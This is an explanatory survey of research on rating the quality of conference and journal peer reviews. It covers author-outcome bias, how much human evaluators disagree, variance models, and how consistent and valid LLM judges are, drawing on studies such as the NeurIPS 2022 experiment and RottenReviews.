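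All of these surveys compare different authors with different papers. Authors whose papers were accepted might have received better reviews or be more generous. The matched pairs from NeurIPS are much more convincing because they compare each author with themselves.

### Correcting authors' ratings

The bias matters most when a conference uses authors' ratings to reward reviewers. For example, two equally good reviewers might each write ten reviews that deserve a 4. If authors add 0.7 points when a review recommends acceptance and subtract 0.7 when it recommends rejection, a reviewer who recommends acceptance nine times averages 4.56, while one who does so once averages 3.44. Awarding prizes by average rating would therefore reward leniency, and reviewers would soon realize this.

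In this example, the organisers could solve the problem by comparing like with like. Both reviewers average 4.7 on their "accept" reviews and 3.3 on their "reject" reviews, so they are equally good. Real ratings are noisier, and nobody knows the size of the bias in advance. Wang and colleagues designed a method that needs only its direction. They assume that each rating has three parts:

rating = true quality + bias from the outcome + noise

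The user supplies an ordering, for instance that the bias in ratings of "accept" reviews is never lower than in ratings of "reject" reviews. A computer then looks for the qualities and biases that fit the ratings best while respecting that order. It does this by minimising

sum of (rating − quality − bias)² + λ × sum of bias²

The number λ controls how much the method attributes to bias. When λ is zero, the method attributes as much as it can. As λ grows towards infinity, the method stops correcting and returns the plain average. To choose a value in between, the method sets aside some of the ratings and tests which λ predicts them best.

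In simulations, the method did better than the plain average when there was bias and some items had many more happy raters than others. When bias was spread evenly, it did about as well as the average. When there was only noise, it did worse, because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there. Wang and colleagues have not tested it on real ratings of reviews. Their closest test combined real class sizes and grades from ten sections of a university statistics course with artificial student ratings.

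The method is also easier to apply to a course than to a review, because each section had about 50 students with a range of grades, whereas a review contains a single recommendation and only a few authors can rate it. If one author rates each review, the ratings cannot distinguish a bad review from an unpopular one. The method makes more sense for scoring reviewers across many papers, but a reviewer may need several conferences to collect enough ratings.

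If "reject" reviews at some conference really were worse, the ordering could lead the method to treat part of that difference as bias and overrate poor reviewers. Wang and colleagues tell users to validate the ordering separately. They also suggest running the method alongside the plain average and looking more closely wherever the two disagree, which is sensible but leaves the difficult cases to a human.

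### Asking authors before they see the verdict

A conference could instead collect authors' ratings before they see anything in the review that might anger them. In *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2025) propose releasing each review in two parts. Authors would first see the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions. They would rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and whether the questions were constructive and showed careful reading. Only then would they see the weaknesses and the paper score, and they could not change their ratings afterwards. Area chairs would see the ratings, and conferences could use them to award badges to the top 10% and 30% of reviewers.

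The drawback is that authors would never rate the criticisms, which are often the most useful part of a review. A reviewer who wrote a careless list of weaknesses would still get a good rating if the summary was fair and the questions were polite.

The first part may also reveal the verdict. In the ICLR analysis, more favourable reviews had longer strengths sections, and ACL's chairs found correlations of 0.28 and 0.37 between the length of the reasons to accept and the two paper scores. Correlations of that size would let authors guess the verdict, though not very reliably. The questions could reveal more. In one of the NeurIPS reviews that Goldberg and colleagues reprinted, both questions repeat objections from the list of weaknesses, one of them almost word for word. Reviewers would have to keep criticism out of their questions, or conferences would have to remove it.

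Reviewers might respond by padding the strengths. Kim, Lee and Lee expect this and recommend a length limit, citing the NeurIPS padding experiment. They also expect authors to give low ratings to reviews that merely list positives, which seems optimistic given that experiment. They would exempt reviewers from being rated on weak papers with few strengths to describe.

A rating stage would also have to use some of the authors' reply time or delay the release of the criticisms. Authors at NeurIPS 2026 had only five days for their first reply, though Kim, Lee and Lee say that their plan fits existing timetables. They acknowledge that ratings could make reviewers harder to recruit, and hope that the badges would make up for it.

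Nobody has yet shown that the two-part release reduces the bias, and its proponents suggest a pilot in a workshop or small conference track. The pilot could also help answer the causal question that the matched pairs left open. Organisers could randomly assign half the authors to answer the two questions after seeing the first part of a review, and the other half after seeing all of it. If the second group favoured "accept" reviews much more than the first did, the cause would have to be the criticisms and scores that only they had seen.

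## How much do human evaluators agree about a review's quality?

A review's length and verdict shift evaluators' scores of it in a predictable direction, but evaluators also disagree in ways that can't be predicted from either. Goldberg and colleagues measured this disagreement in the NeurIPS 2022 study and got some idea of its causes.

### Two evaluators, two reviews

Their simplest measure compares two evaluators who have scored the same two reviews. Suppose Ana gives review A a 5 and review B a 3. If Ben gives them 6 and 5, he and Ana agree, because both put A first. If he gives them 4 and 5, they disagree. If he gives both a 4, he has expressed no preference, and the researchers drop the comparison. The disagreement rate is the share of the remaining comparisons in which the two evaluators ranked the reviews in opposite orders. Only the order counts, so it doesn't matter if one evaluator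 scores more generously than the other.

Evaluators at NeurIPS disagreed on between 28% and 32% of comparisons, depending on whether they were giving the overall score or scoring one of the four criteria. If they had scored at random, they would have disagreed on half, whatever mix of high and low scores they favoured. Evaluators would disagree 30% of the time if they agreed on 40% of comparisons and tossed a coin for the other 60%. That rate corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.4 among the untied pairs.

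Evaluators agree imperfectly, but well above chance. The overall score alone gave 25,346 comparisons. Many of these overlap, because two people who both scored the same four reviews of a paper produce six comparisons. Even so, a gap of 20 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

Excluding ties overstates the agreement. Ties made up 29% of pairs for the overall score and 37–40% for the criteria. An evaluator who ties two reviews either couldn't separate them or didn't try. Counting each tie as half a disagreement, as the win probability does, would raise the disagreement rate for the overall score to about 36%.

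Goldberg and colleagues borrowed the measure from *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017), which applied it to the scores that reviewers gave papers. Those reviewers disagreed in 25–30% of comparisons. Two reviewers seldom review the same two papers, so the rate for each criterion is based on only 513 to 572 comparisons and could easily be off by almost four percentage points. The difference between the disagreement rates for reviews and papers is too small to support a conclusion. Goldberg and colleagues also mention an experiment at NeurIPS (formerly abbreviated NIPS) in 2021, in which people who had written several papers together compared those papers' contributions and disagreed in 32% of cases.

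The 2016 conference asked its reviewers to rank their papers as well as score them, and the rankings disagreed about as often as the scores did, even though ranking rules out ties and differences in how harshly reviewers score. Agreement also depended on which papers the reviewers were comparing. When the 2016 analysis set aside the bottom 70% of papers, reviewers agreed on the order of the rest barely more often than chance. Evaluators of reviews may also agree about very poor reviews and guess about decent ones, but Goldberg and colleagues did not repeat that analysis.

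### How much of a score is about the review?

Goldberg and colleagues used the model already described to estimate how far an organiser can trust a single score, which cannot be judged from a disagreement rate. They took the model from Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference's program and used it for paper scores in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). It splits a score into the review's quality, the evaluator's severity offset and a remainder, and treats each part as a random draw from a bell curve. Goldberg and colleagues then found the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) that best fit the observed scores. Variances are convenient because those of independent parts add up.

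If the variance of quality is 1, the variance of the offsets is 0.441 for external reviewers, 0.432 for the paper's other reviewers, 0.458 for meta-reviewers and 0.780 for authors. The leftover part has a variance of 1.467, larger than the variance of quality.

Goldberg and colleagues stop there, but simple arithmetic on their figures shows what one score is worth. The variance of a single external reviewer's score is 1 + 0.441 + 1.467 = 2.908. Quality makes up 1/2.908 of this, or about 34%. The evaluator's severity makes up 15%, and the leftover part 50%. Averaging the scores of *n* different evaluators divides the last two parts by *n*:

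share due to quality = 1 / (1 + (0.441 + 1.467)/*n*)

With three evaluators the share rises to 61%, and with five to 72%. Reaching 80% would take eight.

The same arithmetic works for the 2014 paper scores, whose fitted variances were 0.19 for the offsets and 1.01 for the leftover part. The 2014 standard deviations in the table are multiplied by 6/9 to convert them from a ten-point scale to a seven-point one.

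| | Scores of reviews, 2022 (external evaluators) | Scores of papers, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of quality | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of severity offsets | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation of the leftover part | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Share due to quality, one score | 34% | 45% |
| Share due to quality, mean of three | 61% | 71% |
| Share due to quality, mean of five | 72% | 81% |

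Reviews differed in quality about as much as papers did, but people scored them less consistently. On these figures, miscalibration is clearly higher among evaluators than among paper reviewers, though Goldberg and colleagues call it similar, or "at least as high". This could be partly because the 2014 reviewers were deciding which papers to accept, while the 2022 evaluators were volunteers whose scores had no consequences.

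Judgements of papers submitted to journals are similarly noisy. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average intraclass correlation of 0.34. This statistic estimates the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between manuscripts, so it is comparable to the 34% above.

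Under the model, a share of 34% means that if one review really is a point better than another on the seven-point scale, a single evaluator who scores both would put them in the right order about 78% of the time. With a two-point gap, that rises to 94%. This is accurate enough to catch a terrible review, but not to choose between two fairly good ones for a prize. Random errors do less harm in a randomised trial, where they favour neither side, but a trial that scores each review once still needs nearly three times as many reviews as one with perfect scores.

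### What the calculation assumes

The averages improve this fast only if evaluators' errors are independent. Errors that evaluators share, such as length bias, count as quality in the model, so the share due to real usefulness must be below 34%.

The calculation also assumes that different people score different reviews. If the same three people scored every review, their offsets would affect all reviews equally and cancel out in any comparison.

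The model fits authors worst. Some of their large offset variance (0.78) is probably author-outcome bias, although Goldberg and colleagues interpret it as a sign that some authors are much harsher graders than others. Most authors scored the reviews of only one or two papers. An author whose paper got four hostile reviews might mark down all four, which would appear in the model as a harsh author. Averaging scores wouldn't remove this bias, since co-authors tend to resent the same reviews.

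When a paper received both friendly and hostile reviews, the same bias would add to the leftover variance. The model fits one leftover variance for all four roles, so the authors' scores may have raised it for everyone. If so, one external reviewer's score would be worth somewhat more than 34%. Fitting a separate leftover variance for each role would show whether this happened, and whether people who had handled the paper agree more than outsiders do.

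The remaining disagreement mixes slips with settled differences of opinion. Separating them requires the same person to score the same review twice. Superchi and colleagues list two tools whose developers tried this. Raters using the Review Quality Instrument matched their earlier scores perfectly. For the other tool, which Landkroon and colleagues published in 2006, the intraclass correlation was 0.66–0.88 between repeated scores by the same rater, compared with 0.62 between different raters. Raters using this second tool were not entirely consistent with themselves, which suggests that slips account for some of the disagreement.

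### Turning four marks into one score

Goldberg and colleagues use the term "subjectivity" for cases where two evaluators agree on everything specific about a review but still give it different overall scores. For example, both may find that the reviewer understood the paper and gave useful advice but barely supported the criticisms. One might give the review a 5 because the paper's authors can use the advice, while the other gives it a 3 because the area chair can't rely on the criticisms.

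To measure it, they looked for a single rule that converts the marks on the four criteria into an overall score. The rule can take any form, as long as raising one mark while keeping the others fixed never lowers the overall score. The best rule is the one with the smallest average gap between its scores and the evaluators' overall scores, and that average gap is the *loss*. If three evaluators gave a review identical marks on the criteria but overall scores of 4, 5 and 5, the best rule would give 5, and the loss would be a third of a point.

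The loss was about 0.45 points. For 33,371 reviews of papers at the same conference, it was 0.40 after rescaling from ten points to seven. The two forms had different criteria, so the small difference between these losses means little.

If the criteria had no bearing on the overall score, the best rule would be to guess 4 every time, and the loss would be about 1 point, given the spread of scores in the variance model. The actual loss is 0.45, so using the four marks removes more than half of that loss. Evaluators also disagreed about as often on each criterion as on the overall score. They seem to disagree mostly about whether a review is, for example, well supported, and less about how much support should count.

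The low loss may not reflect a shared view of what matters. Some evaluators may decide on the overall score first and then choose marks on the criteria to match. The padding experiment gave a hint of this, since useless text raised the marks on every criterion. The loss also includes anything evaluators cared about that the form left out, so it doesn't measure only differing priorities. The four roles did not seem to have different priorities, because separate rules for authors, reviewers, meta-reviewers and outsiders predicted the scores no better than one common rule.

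### Journal editors seem to agree better

Older studies of medical journals found agreement far above 0.34. In 1994, Irene Feurer and colleagues tested a seven-question, 14-point grading form at the *Journal of Vascular and Interventional Radiology*. Superchi and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.84 between raters for this form. For the total score on the Review Quality Instrument, they report a weighted kappa of 0.83, which is roughly comparable.

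More recent figures are lower, though still better than at NeurIPS. In *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026), pairs of editors at the *British Medical Journal* scored reviews by doctoral students. They used the instrument's single question on overall quality, which they routinely answer for every review the journal receives. The three pairs' weighted kappas were 0.49, 0.50 and 0.53. The earlier figure of 0.83 may be higher partly because it was for a score combining several answers, which averages out some of the errors in each. With another version of the instrument, two editors' weighted kappas on the separate questions were only 0.38–0.67.

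Love, Messman and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation*, studied four editors of an emergency-medicine journal's special issue on education. The senior editor and one of three associate editors independently scored each of 90 reviews from 1 to 5, using a rubric that described each score. They gave identical scores to 37.8% of the reviews and scores one point apart to another 47.8%. The intraclass correlation was 0.795, which the paper calls excellent, but that figure is for the average of two editors' scores. The equivalent for a single editor is about 0.66. For the average of two external evaluators at NeurIPS, the correlation would be 0.51.

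One possible reason journal editors agree more than conference volunteers is that a few editors who work together can develop a common standard, which thousands of strangers can't. The mix of reviews also matters, because an intraclass correlation rises when reviews differ more in quality, even if the raters are no more careful. Love's editors used the whole scale, and 17 of the 90 reviews averaged 1.5 or less. Their judgements were also less independent than the blinded scores suggest, because both editors knew the reviewers' names and the associate editor had recommended a decision on each paper to the senior editor.

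Small samples add to the uncertainty. At the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, the intraclass correlations for 11 manuscripts ranged from −4.5 to 0.99. Leaving out one manuscript narrowed the range to 0.87–0.99.

The planted-flaw study from 1998 also produced a well-known reliability figure. *Reliability of editors' subjective quality ratings of peer reviews of manuscripts* (Callaham, Baxt and colleagues, 1998) collected ratings of 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers over three and a half years, and reports a "within-reviewer" intraclass correlation of 0.44. This figure compares ratings of different reviews written by the same person, and shows that reviewers who do well once tend to do well again. Superchi and colleagues mistakenly list it as agreement between raters. Even if two editors agreed perfectly about every review, the figure would still be low if the quality of each reviewer's work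 was erratic.

The study is more useful as a test of validity. Among the 124 reviewers who received the invented manuscript, a reviewer's average rating correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported. Highly rated reviewers found twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. But each average covered about ten reviews, if these reviewers were typical, so a single rating would have predicted the number of flaws much less well. Editors also tended to give lower ratings to reviewers who often recommended acceptance (a correlation of −0.34), the opposite of what authors do.

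### Training and guidelines

There is little evidence that training helps evaluators agree. Love and colleagues paused after 14 manuscripts to discuss their differences and reworded the rubric. They couldn't show that this improved agreement, because in earlier years only one editor had scored each review. Written instructions don't explain why agreement varied in older studies. Superchi and colleagues found that 16 of 24 tools didn't define how to score. One of those 16 was Feurer's, which had the highest intraclass correlation they list for a whole form. Landkroon's tool described every step of its scale, but its intraclass correlation was only 0.62.

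In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), instructors on a German university course put much more effort into grading reviews. They graded students' reviews of each other's research proposals on 24 narrow criteria, spending 20–40 minutes on each review. One group of instructors met weekly to discuss difficult cases, and a second group had a recorded training session and a discussion with the first. Agreement was 0.89 on a measure that gives partial credit for close marks. But Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, averaged just 0.13, and it was 0.02 for the criteria on suggestions for improvement.

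Small teams have agreed more when answering fewer or broader questions. Kuznetsov and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.55 on three aspects of a review under a new guideline. Two annotators for *TADDLE* (2026), a system that detects deficient AI-written reviews, reached a weighted kappa of 0.73 on overall quality.

Choosing evaluators who know the subject may matter as much as training them. In *ReviewScore* (2025), annotators judged whether individual points in reviews were misinformed, and their overall agreement was 0.489 (alpha). The researchers examined the disagreements and found that most came from annotators whose own work had little to do with the reviewed paper.

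None of these studies randomly assigned evaluators to training, so its effect is uncertain. The NeurIPS variances suggest that even if training made all evaluators equally strict, removing severity offsets entirely, quality's share of the variance in a single external score would rise only from 34% to about 41%. Raising it further would require training that changes what evaluators notice and value. Love and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, because they think experts legitimately see different things in a review. They suggest that editors aim to rank reviews consistently without insisting on identical scores.

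### The same marks can look reliable or unreliable

The gap between 0.89 and 0.13 in the German course comes from the choice of statistic. On several criteria, over 90% of the marks were the same. Two instructors who give almost every review the same mark will almost always agree, even if they can't tell which reviews deserve a different one.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into individual criticisms and had scientists judge whether each criticism was correct. Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms and gave the same answer for 85.8%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28, or "fair" on the usual scale. Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, was 0.82, or "almost perfect".

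Kappa and AC1 differ in how much agreement they attribute to chance. The scientists accepted nearly nine in ten criticisms. Two people accepting criticisms at random at that rate would agree about 80% of the time, so the observed agreement of 85.8% yields a low kappa. AC1 is based on the assumption that raters guess only on hard cases, which puts chance agreement here at about 20%. Kim, Yoon and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be very low when almost all the answers are the same.

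Their preference is reasonable for describing how often two scientists give the same answer, but someone who wants to find the bad criticisms needs to know how often the scientists agree that a criticism is wrong. If both scientists were equally strict, the published figures imply that out of every 100 criticisms, they both accepted about 82, both rejected about 4, and split over the other 14. So they both rejected fewer than a quarter of the 18 or so criticisms that at least one of them thought were wrong.

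## Could a language model grade whole reviews more consistently than people?

Evaluators disagree partly because there are so many of them. At NeurIPS 2022, thousands of people scored a few reviews each, and everyone had their own idea of what deserves a 5. A conference could instead have one LLM score every review under the same instructions. Goldberg and colleagues suggest looking into partly or fully automated evaluation of reviews.

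### What one fixed judge removes

A single LLM judge applies the same rubric, or set of scoring instructions, to every review. Anyone with access to the model can run it again and check the result. The model also has no paper at the conference, so its judgements can't be biased by having its own paper rejected, as an author's can.

Grading reviews with a model is also cheap. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that writes entire reviews for about $1.20 each, using some 20 calls to a model. Judging a review can take a single call. A conference the size of NeurIPS 2025 with four reviews per paper would have about 86,000 reviews, and judging them all would cost around $100,000 even at $1.20 each. People who spent half an hour on each review, like the instructors on the German course, would need 43,000 hours.

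If one judge scores every review, differences in severity between judges no longer affect comparisons. In the variance model fitted to the NeurIPS scores, this raises the share of variance due to quality only from 34% to 1 / (1 + 1.467), or 41%, because the leftover variance remains. Averaging three external evaluators raises the share to 61%. To match that, a single judge would need a leftover variance of about 0.64, less than half the human figure of 1.467.

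An LLM might grade whole reviews more consistently than people, but using a single judge isn't enough to ensure that. Running the model several times and averaging the scores reduces its random errors but leaves its stable reactions to particular reviews. With only one judge, no other scores offset those reactions.

### How a model grades a review

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, used a typical whole-review judge to compare human and AI reviews of 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 31 published in *Nature Communications*. They gave GPT-5 the full text of a paper and one review of it, and told it to rate the review, not the paper. The rubric closely follows the NeurIPS 2022 form, with the same seven-step overall score and four criteria, but adds a fifth criterion, conciseness. The software enforces a fixed answer format, so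 every criterion gets a number, and GPT-5 also writes reasons and advice for the reviewer.

The prompt also includes instructions to avoid bunching scores in the middle and to separate strong reviews from weak ones "according to human preference". Following that last instruction means predicting what people would like, which may include padding. The rubric still gives a "short and dismissive" review as an example of the lowest score.

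| Reviews written by | Overall score, ICLR (1 to 7) | Overall score, *Nature Communications* (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Llama 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| People | 3.5 | 4.6 |

GPT-5 gave its own reviews an average of 5.0 out of 5 on four of the five criteria at both venues, with almost no variation between papers. These scores are consistent, but they don't show which of those reviews are best. They may also be too high. Fichtl and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 could favour text like its own, and they didn't have independent experts check its scores because that would have cost too much.

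The scores hardly depended on whether a paper was accepted. At ICLR, the averages for accepted and rejected papers differed by at most 0.37 points on any criterion. This is encouraging, but testing directly for the bias that authors showed would require comparing favourable and unfavourable reviews of the same paper.

A rubric with several criteria may also measure fewer things than it lists. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) proposes nine dimensions of reasoning in a review, but finds that its LLM judge merged them into one dominant factor. The judge's scores on each dimension apparently reflected an overall assessment of the review, as the NeurIPS evaluators' scores for the padded reviews also seem to have done.

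### The same answer twice

Whether a model gives the same verdict twice depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. According to earlier studies summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), LLM judges give the same verdict over 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Fichtl and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its default temperature of 1.

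Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical scores. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 60 physics essays a mark out of 20 in each of six runs at temperature 0. Only about 10% of the essays got the same mark every time. The two findings are compatible, because it is easier to repeat a verdict from a short list than an exact mark out of 20, and a company that hosts a model may run it slightly differently from day to day.

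The order of the essays was more stable than the marks. The model's rankings from different runs correlated at about 0.85 with each other, but at only about 0.1 with the human markers' ranking.

The largest of these studies separates the sources of variation. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model scored each essay three times at a temperature of 0.7. Grading a school essay is easier in some ways than judging a review, since it doesn't require reading a research paper, but the scores have the same sources of variation.

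| Source of variation | Share of variance | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays that the models agree on | 60% | |
| Each model's severity | 17% | Use one model throughout |
| Each model's reactions to particular essays and topics | 15% | Average several different models |
| Differences between repeated runs | 8% | Average several runs |

Differences between runs are the smallest part of the variation. A single run was dependable by the usual standard for nine of the 12 models, and the other three needed two runs. More runs would make little difference.

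The 60% that the models share includes any mistakes they have in common. On these figures, single scores from two different models would correlate at about 0.7, but each model's scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56. Part of that gap comes from noise in the human scores, which were taken from websites that correct practice essays. On a second set of essays, in English, the best models' scores correlated with one trained rater's at 0.51 to 0.69, while a second trained rater's scores correlated with the first's at 0.62 to 0.77. The models were therefore not much worse than people at ranking these essays, though they were clearly more consistent than accurate.

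An LLM judge could easily reward a review for including a pasted abstract. It would do so on every run, so averaging its runs wouldn't help. A group of human evaluators would include some who noticed the padding and weren't impressed. Replacing the group with one model would remove the disagreement between evaluators, but it would also remove the correct judgements of those who noticed the padding.

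### The same judge next year

Differences in severity cancel out only if the same judge grades every review, and models differ in severity far more than trained people do. In Sunkavalli's study, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below them. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

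A new version of a model is in effect a new judge. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores noticeably. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores for the same essays by an average of 133 points. A conference that updated its judge between two years might conclude that its reviewers had become much worse. It might have no choice about updating, since the provider withdrew one of the 12 models partway through the study.

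Organisers can detect such a shift by having both versions score a fixed set of old reviews. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to catch four of the five shifts, and the smallest shift took about 100. Correcting the scores is harder. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate each model's average offset and subtracted it, the typical error fell only from 191 points to 160. Most of the error varied from essay to essay, so no single correction could remove it.

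### Scoring one review or comparing two

One can show the judge two reviews of the same paper and ask which is better, instead of asking for a score. A judge that is harsh on everything can still choose correctly, and comparison makes it harder to rate everything as middling. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that LLM judges often gave almost identical scores to two research ideas. The judges did better when asked to compare the two directly, but still matched the scientists' preferences only 53–61% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Their choices also changed when the researchers reworded the question in a logically equivalent way.

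A judge may also favour whichever review it reads first. Goyal and colleagues randomised the order so that this bias wouldn't help one side overall, but it can still affect individual verdicts. To correct for this, one can ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the reviews, and count a changed answer as a tie. Ties are also useful because two reviews can be equally good. *ProReviewer* (2026), for instance, allows human evaluators to choose a tie on each of four criteria and instructs them to ignore length.

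Comparing reviews in pairs suits research, where the question is usually whether one group of reviews is better than another. It is less convenient for choosing a conference's best reviewers. Four reviews of one paper make six pairs, but 100 reviews make 4,950, and most of them would involve two different papers. The judge would then have to decide whether a good review of a simple paper is better than a fair review of a difficult one.

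Goyal and colleagues also use a method halfway between the two. The judge reads one AI review alongside all the human reviews of the same paper. It finds the strongest points any human reviewer made, counts those as a 5, and scores the AI review from 1 to 10 relative to them. This gives the scale a reference point, but that point shifts with the quality of the human reviews, so the same AI review would score higher if the paper's human reviewers had been careless.

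### RottenReviews

*RottenReviews* (Ebrahimi, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of how language models compare with people at judging whole reviews. All nine authors work at Reviewerly, a company that hosts the dataset, and one is also at the University of Toronto. Reviewerly has an interest in peer review and may have a stake in the findings, but the data and code are public, so other researchers can check the results.

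The researchers took 50 papers from each of four venues: NeurIPS, ICLR, the *Semantic Web Journal* and F1000Research, a platform that publishes reviews alongside papers in many fields. Eighteen graduate students in AI and machine learning rated the papers' 753 reviews. Each student rated reviews of papers in a familiar area. For each paper, they saw the title, the abstract and all the reviews, with reviewers' names and recommendations removed. The researchers paid the students and threw out any set of ratings completed in under five minutes.

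The students rated 13 dimensions, including comprehensiveness, factuality, fairness, politeness and actionability (whether the authors could act on the advice). They graded most of these on a six-step scale from "irrelevant" to "outstanding" and scored overall quality from 0 to 100. Three models then did the same task at temperature 0: GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and two smaller models that anyone can download, Phi-4 and Qwen-3. Each model saw the title, the abstract and one review at a time.

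GPT-4o did best on overall quality, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.38 against the human ratings. Ignoring ties, that means it put about 69% of pairs of reviews in the same order as the students did. No model reached a tau of 0.5 on any dimension. Agreement was highest on comprehensiveness and fairly high on whether the review was positive or negative, but poor on politeness, readability, fairness and factuality.

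Low agreement on factuality is unsurprising, because neither the students nor the models had the full paper and so had little chance of telling whether a criticism was correct. The students had an advantage over the models because they could compare a review with the others on the same paper.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then trained much simpler statistical models to predict a review's overall rating from its length, number of references, number of questions, politeness, readability and a few other features. On reviews not used in training, linear regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, both exceeded a tau of 0.45 and did better than all the LLMs. The comparison somewhat favours the simple models, because they were trained on the students' ratings and GPT-4o was not. However, a small Llama 3 model that the researchers also trained on the ratings did better than GPT-4o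 but still did worse than the simple models, perhaps because a few hundred reviews are too few to train an LLM well.

### When people are the answer key

In *RottenReviews*, the tau between the students' overall ratings and the word count was 0.51. Ranking the reviews from longest to shortest would have agreed with the students better than GPT-4o did. It would also have done about as well as the statistical models, although Ebrahimi and colleagues calculated those results on separate parts of the data, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. The statistical models may have learned little more than to prefer long reviews.

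Some of that weight on length may have been justified, because longer reviews in the F1000Research data also referred to specific sections and figures more often (tau of 0.54). But the NeurIPS experiment showed that people also reward length that adds nothing, and the students, who hadn't read the papers, probably relied on cues like length more than the NeurIPS evaluators did. The 0.51 therefore reflects an unknown mixture of good judgement and length bias.

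This makes agreement with people hard to interpret. Suppose review A is better than B, and B is better than C, but C is full of padding and the human evaluators rank them C, A, B. A judge that copies the evaluators' preference for length will give the same ranking, for a tau of 1. If another judge ignores the padding and ranks them A, B, C, it will agree with the evaluators on only one of the three pairs, for a tau of −1/3. Anyone who treats the human ratings as a gold standard will then reject the better judge.

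So GPT-4o's 0.38 doesn't prove that it judged badly, but it isn't evidence that it judged well either, since a judge can also disagree with people by making its own mistakes. A simple check would be to sort the 753 reviews into groups of similar length and calculate tau within each group. If a judge still agreed with the students within those groups, it must be responding to something besides length. A better check would use a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's overall impression, such as the flaws that researchers planted in the 1998 manuscript.

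The outcome of the review process is not an obvious substitute for human judgements of reviews. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* found no detectable link between its measure of reasoning in a review and acceptance decisions, meta-reviews or area chairs' flags. The measure may be at fault, but a decision also depends on the paper and the other reviews.

### Newer judges

The three models used as judges in *RottenReviews* are now well out of date. Goyal and colleagues used a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with web search, and compared its judgements with those of human experts on 100 papers. The correlation was 0.53, and the model and the experts agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

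These results look very different, and they probably describe different tasks. Agreement of 88% gives a kappa of 0.76 only if chance agreement is 50%, as expected if the judge and the experts were choosing the better of two reviews in random order. The correlation of 0.53 presumably refers to numerical scores. If so, the judge was much better at choosing between two reviews than at scoring how good each one was.

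Picking the better review may also have been easy. In the main study, the judge preferred ScholarPeer's reviews to those of one older system in over 99% of cases. If many of the pairs that the experts saw were nearly as lopsided, we would learn little from high agreement about how well the judge compares two decent reviews. Kappa corrects only for agreement expected by chance, which doesn't rise when the choices are easy, because in a random order the better review still comes first half the time.

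Goyal and colleagues also report that the average score of ScholarPeer's reviews barely changed between three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on the ten-point scale. But most random errors cancel in an average over 1,786 papers. If the errors were independent, a single review's score could vary with a standard deviation of about 0.4 (0.01 × √1,786) and the average would still be this steady. The average is steady enough for comparing two systems, but that much variation in single scores could change the order of two similar reviews.

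Averaging also helps to explain the high agreement between models and people in *ActReview* (2026), which introduces another review-writing system. GPT-5.4, a Claude model and human annotators compared the same pairs of outputs, which gave each system a win rate on each criterion. GPT-5.4's win rates had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the human ones, and Claude's had 0.899. The models' win rates were within two percentage points of the human ones on average. On individual pairs, the two models agreed with each other 86% of the time on one task and 83% on the other, with kappas of 0.73 and 0.68. Current models therefore seem good enough to find out which of several systems people prefer. Deciding whether one reviewer deserves a prize or a penalty is harder, because there are far fewer judgements to average.

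### How well would a person do?

A correlation of 0.53 is hard to interpret without knowing how well a human evaluator would have done on the same test. That depends on whether the test compares the evaluator with one person or with the average of several people. An average is easier to match because individual errors partly cancel out.

With the NeurIPS variances, the model gives an expected correlation of 0.34 between the scores of two external evaluators. One evaluator's scores would correlate at 0.46 with the average of three others, and at 0.50 with the average of five. An LLM judge that correlated at 0.46 with the average of three evaluators would therefore be only as good as one evaluator, even though 0.46 is higher than the 0.34 between two evaluators. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlation of 0.53 would be excellent against a single NeurIPS evaluator but ordinary against the average of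 eight.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this mistake in research on software engineering. In one study, six people rated how well 400 short notes explained the reasons for a change to a program. GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.75 (alpha), while the six people's agreement with each other was 0.69, so GPT-4 seemed to be ahead. When He, Shan and colleagues instead compared each person's ratings with the median of the other five, the agreement was 0.78, slightly higher than GPT-4's.

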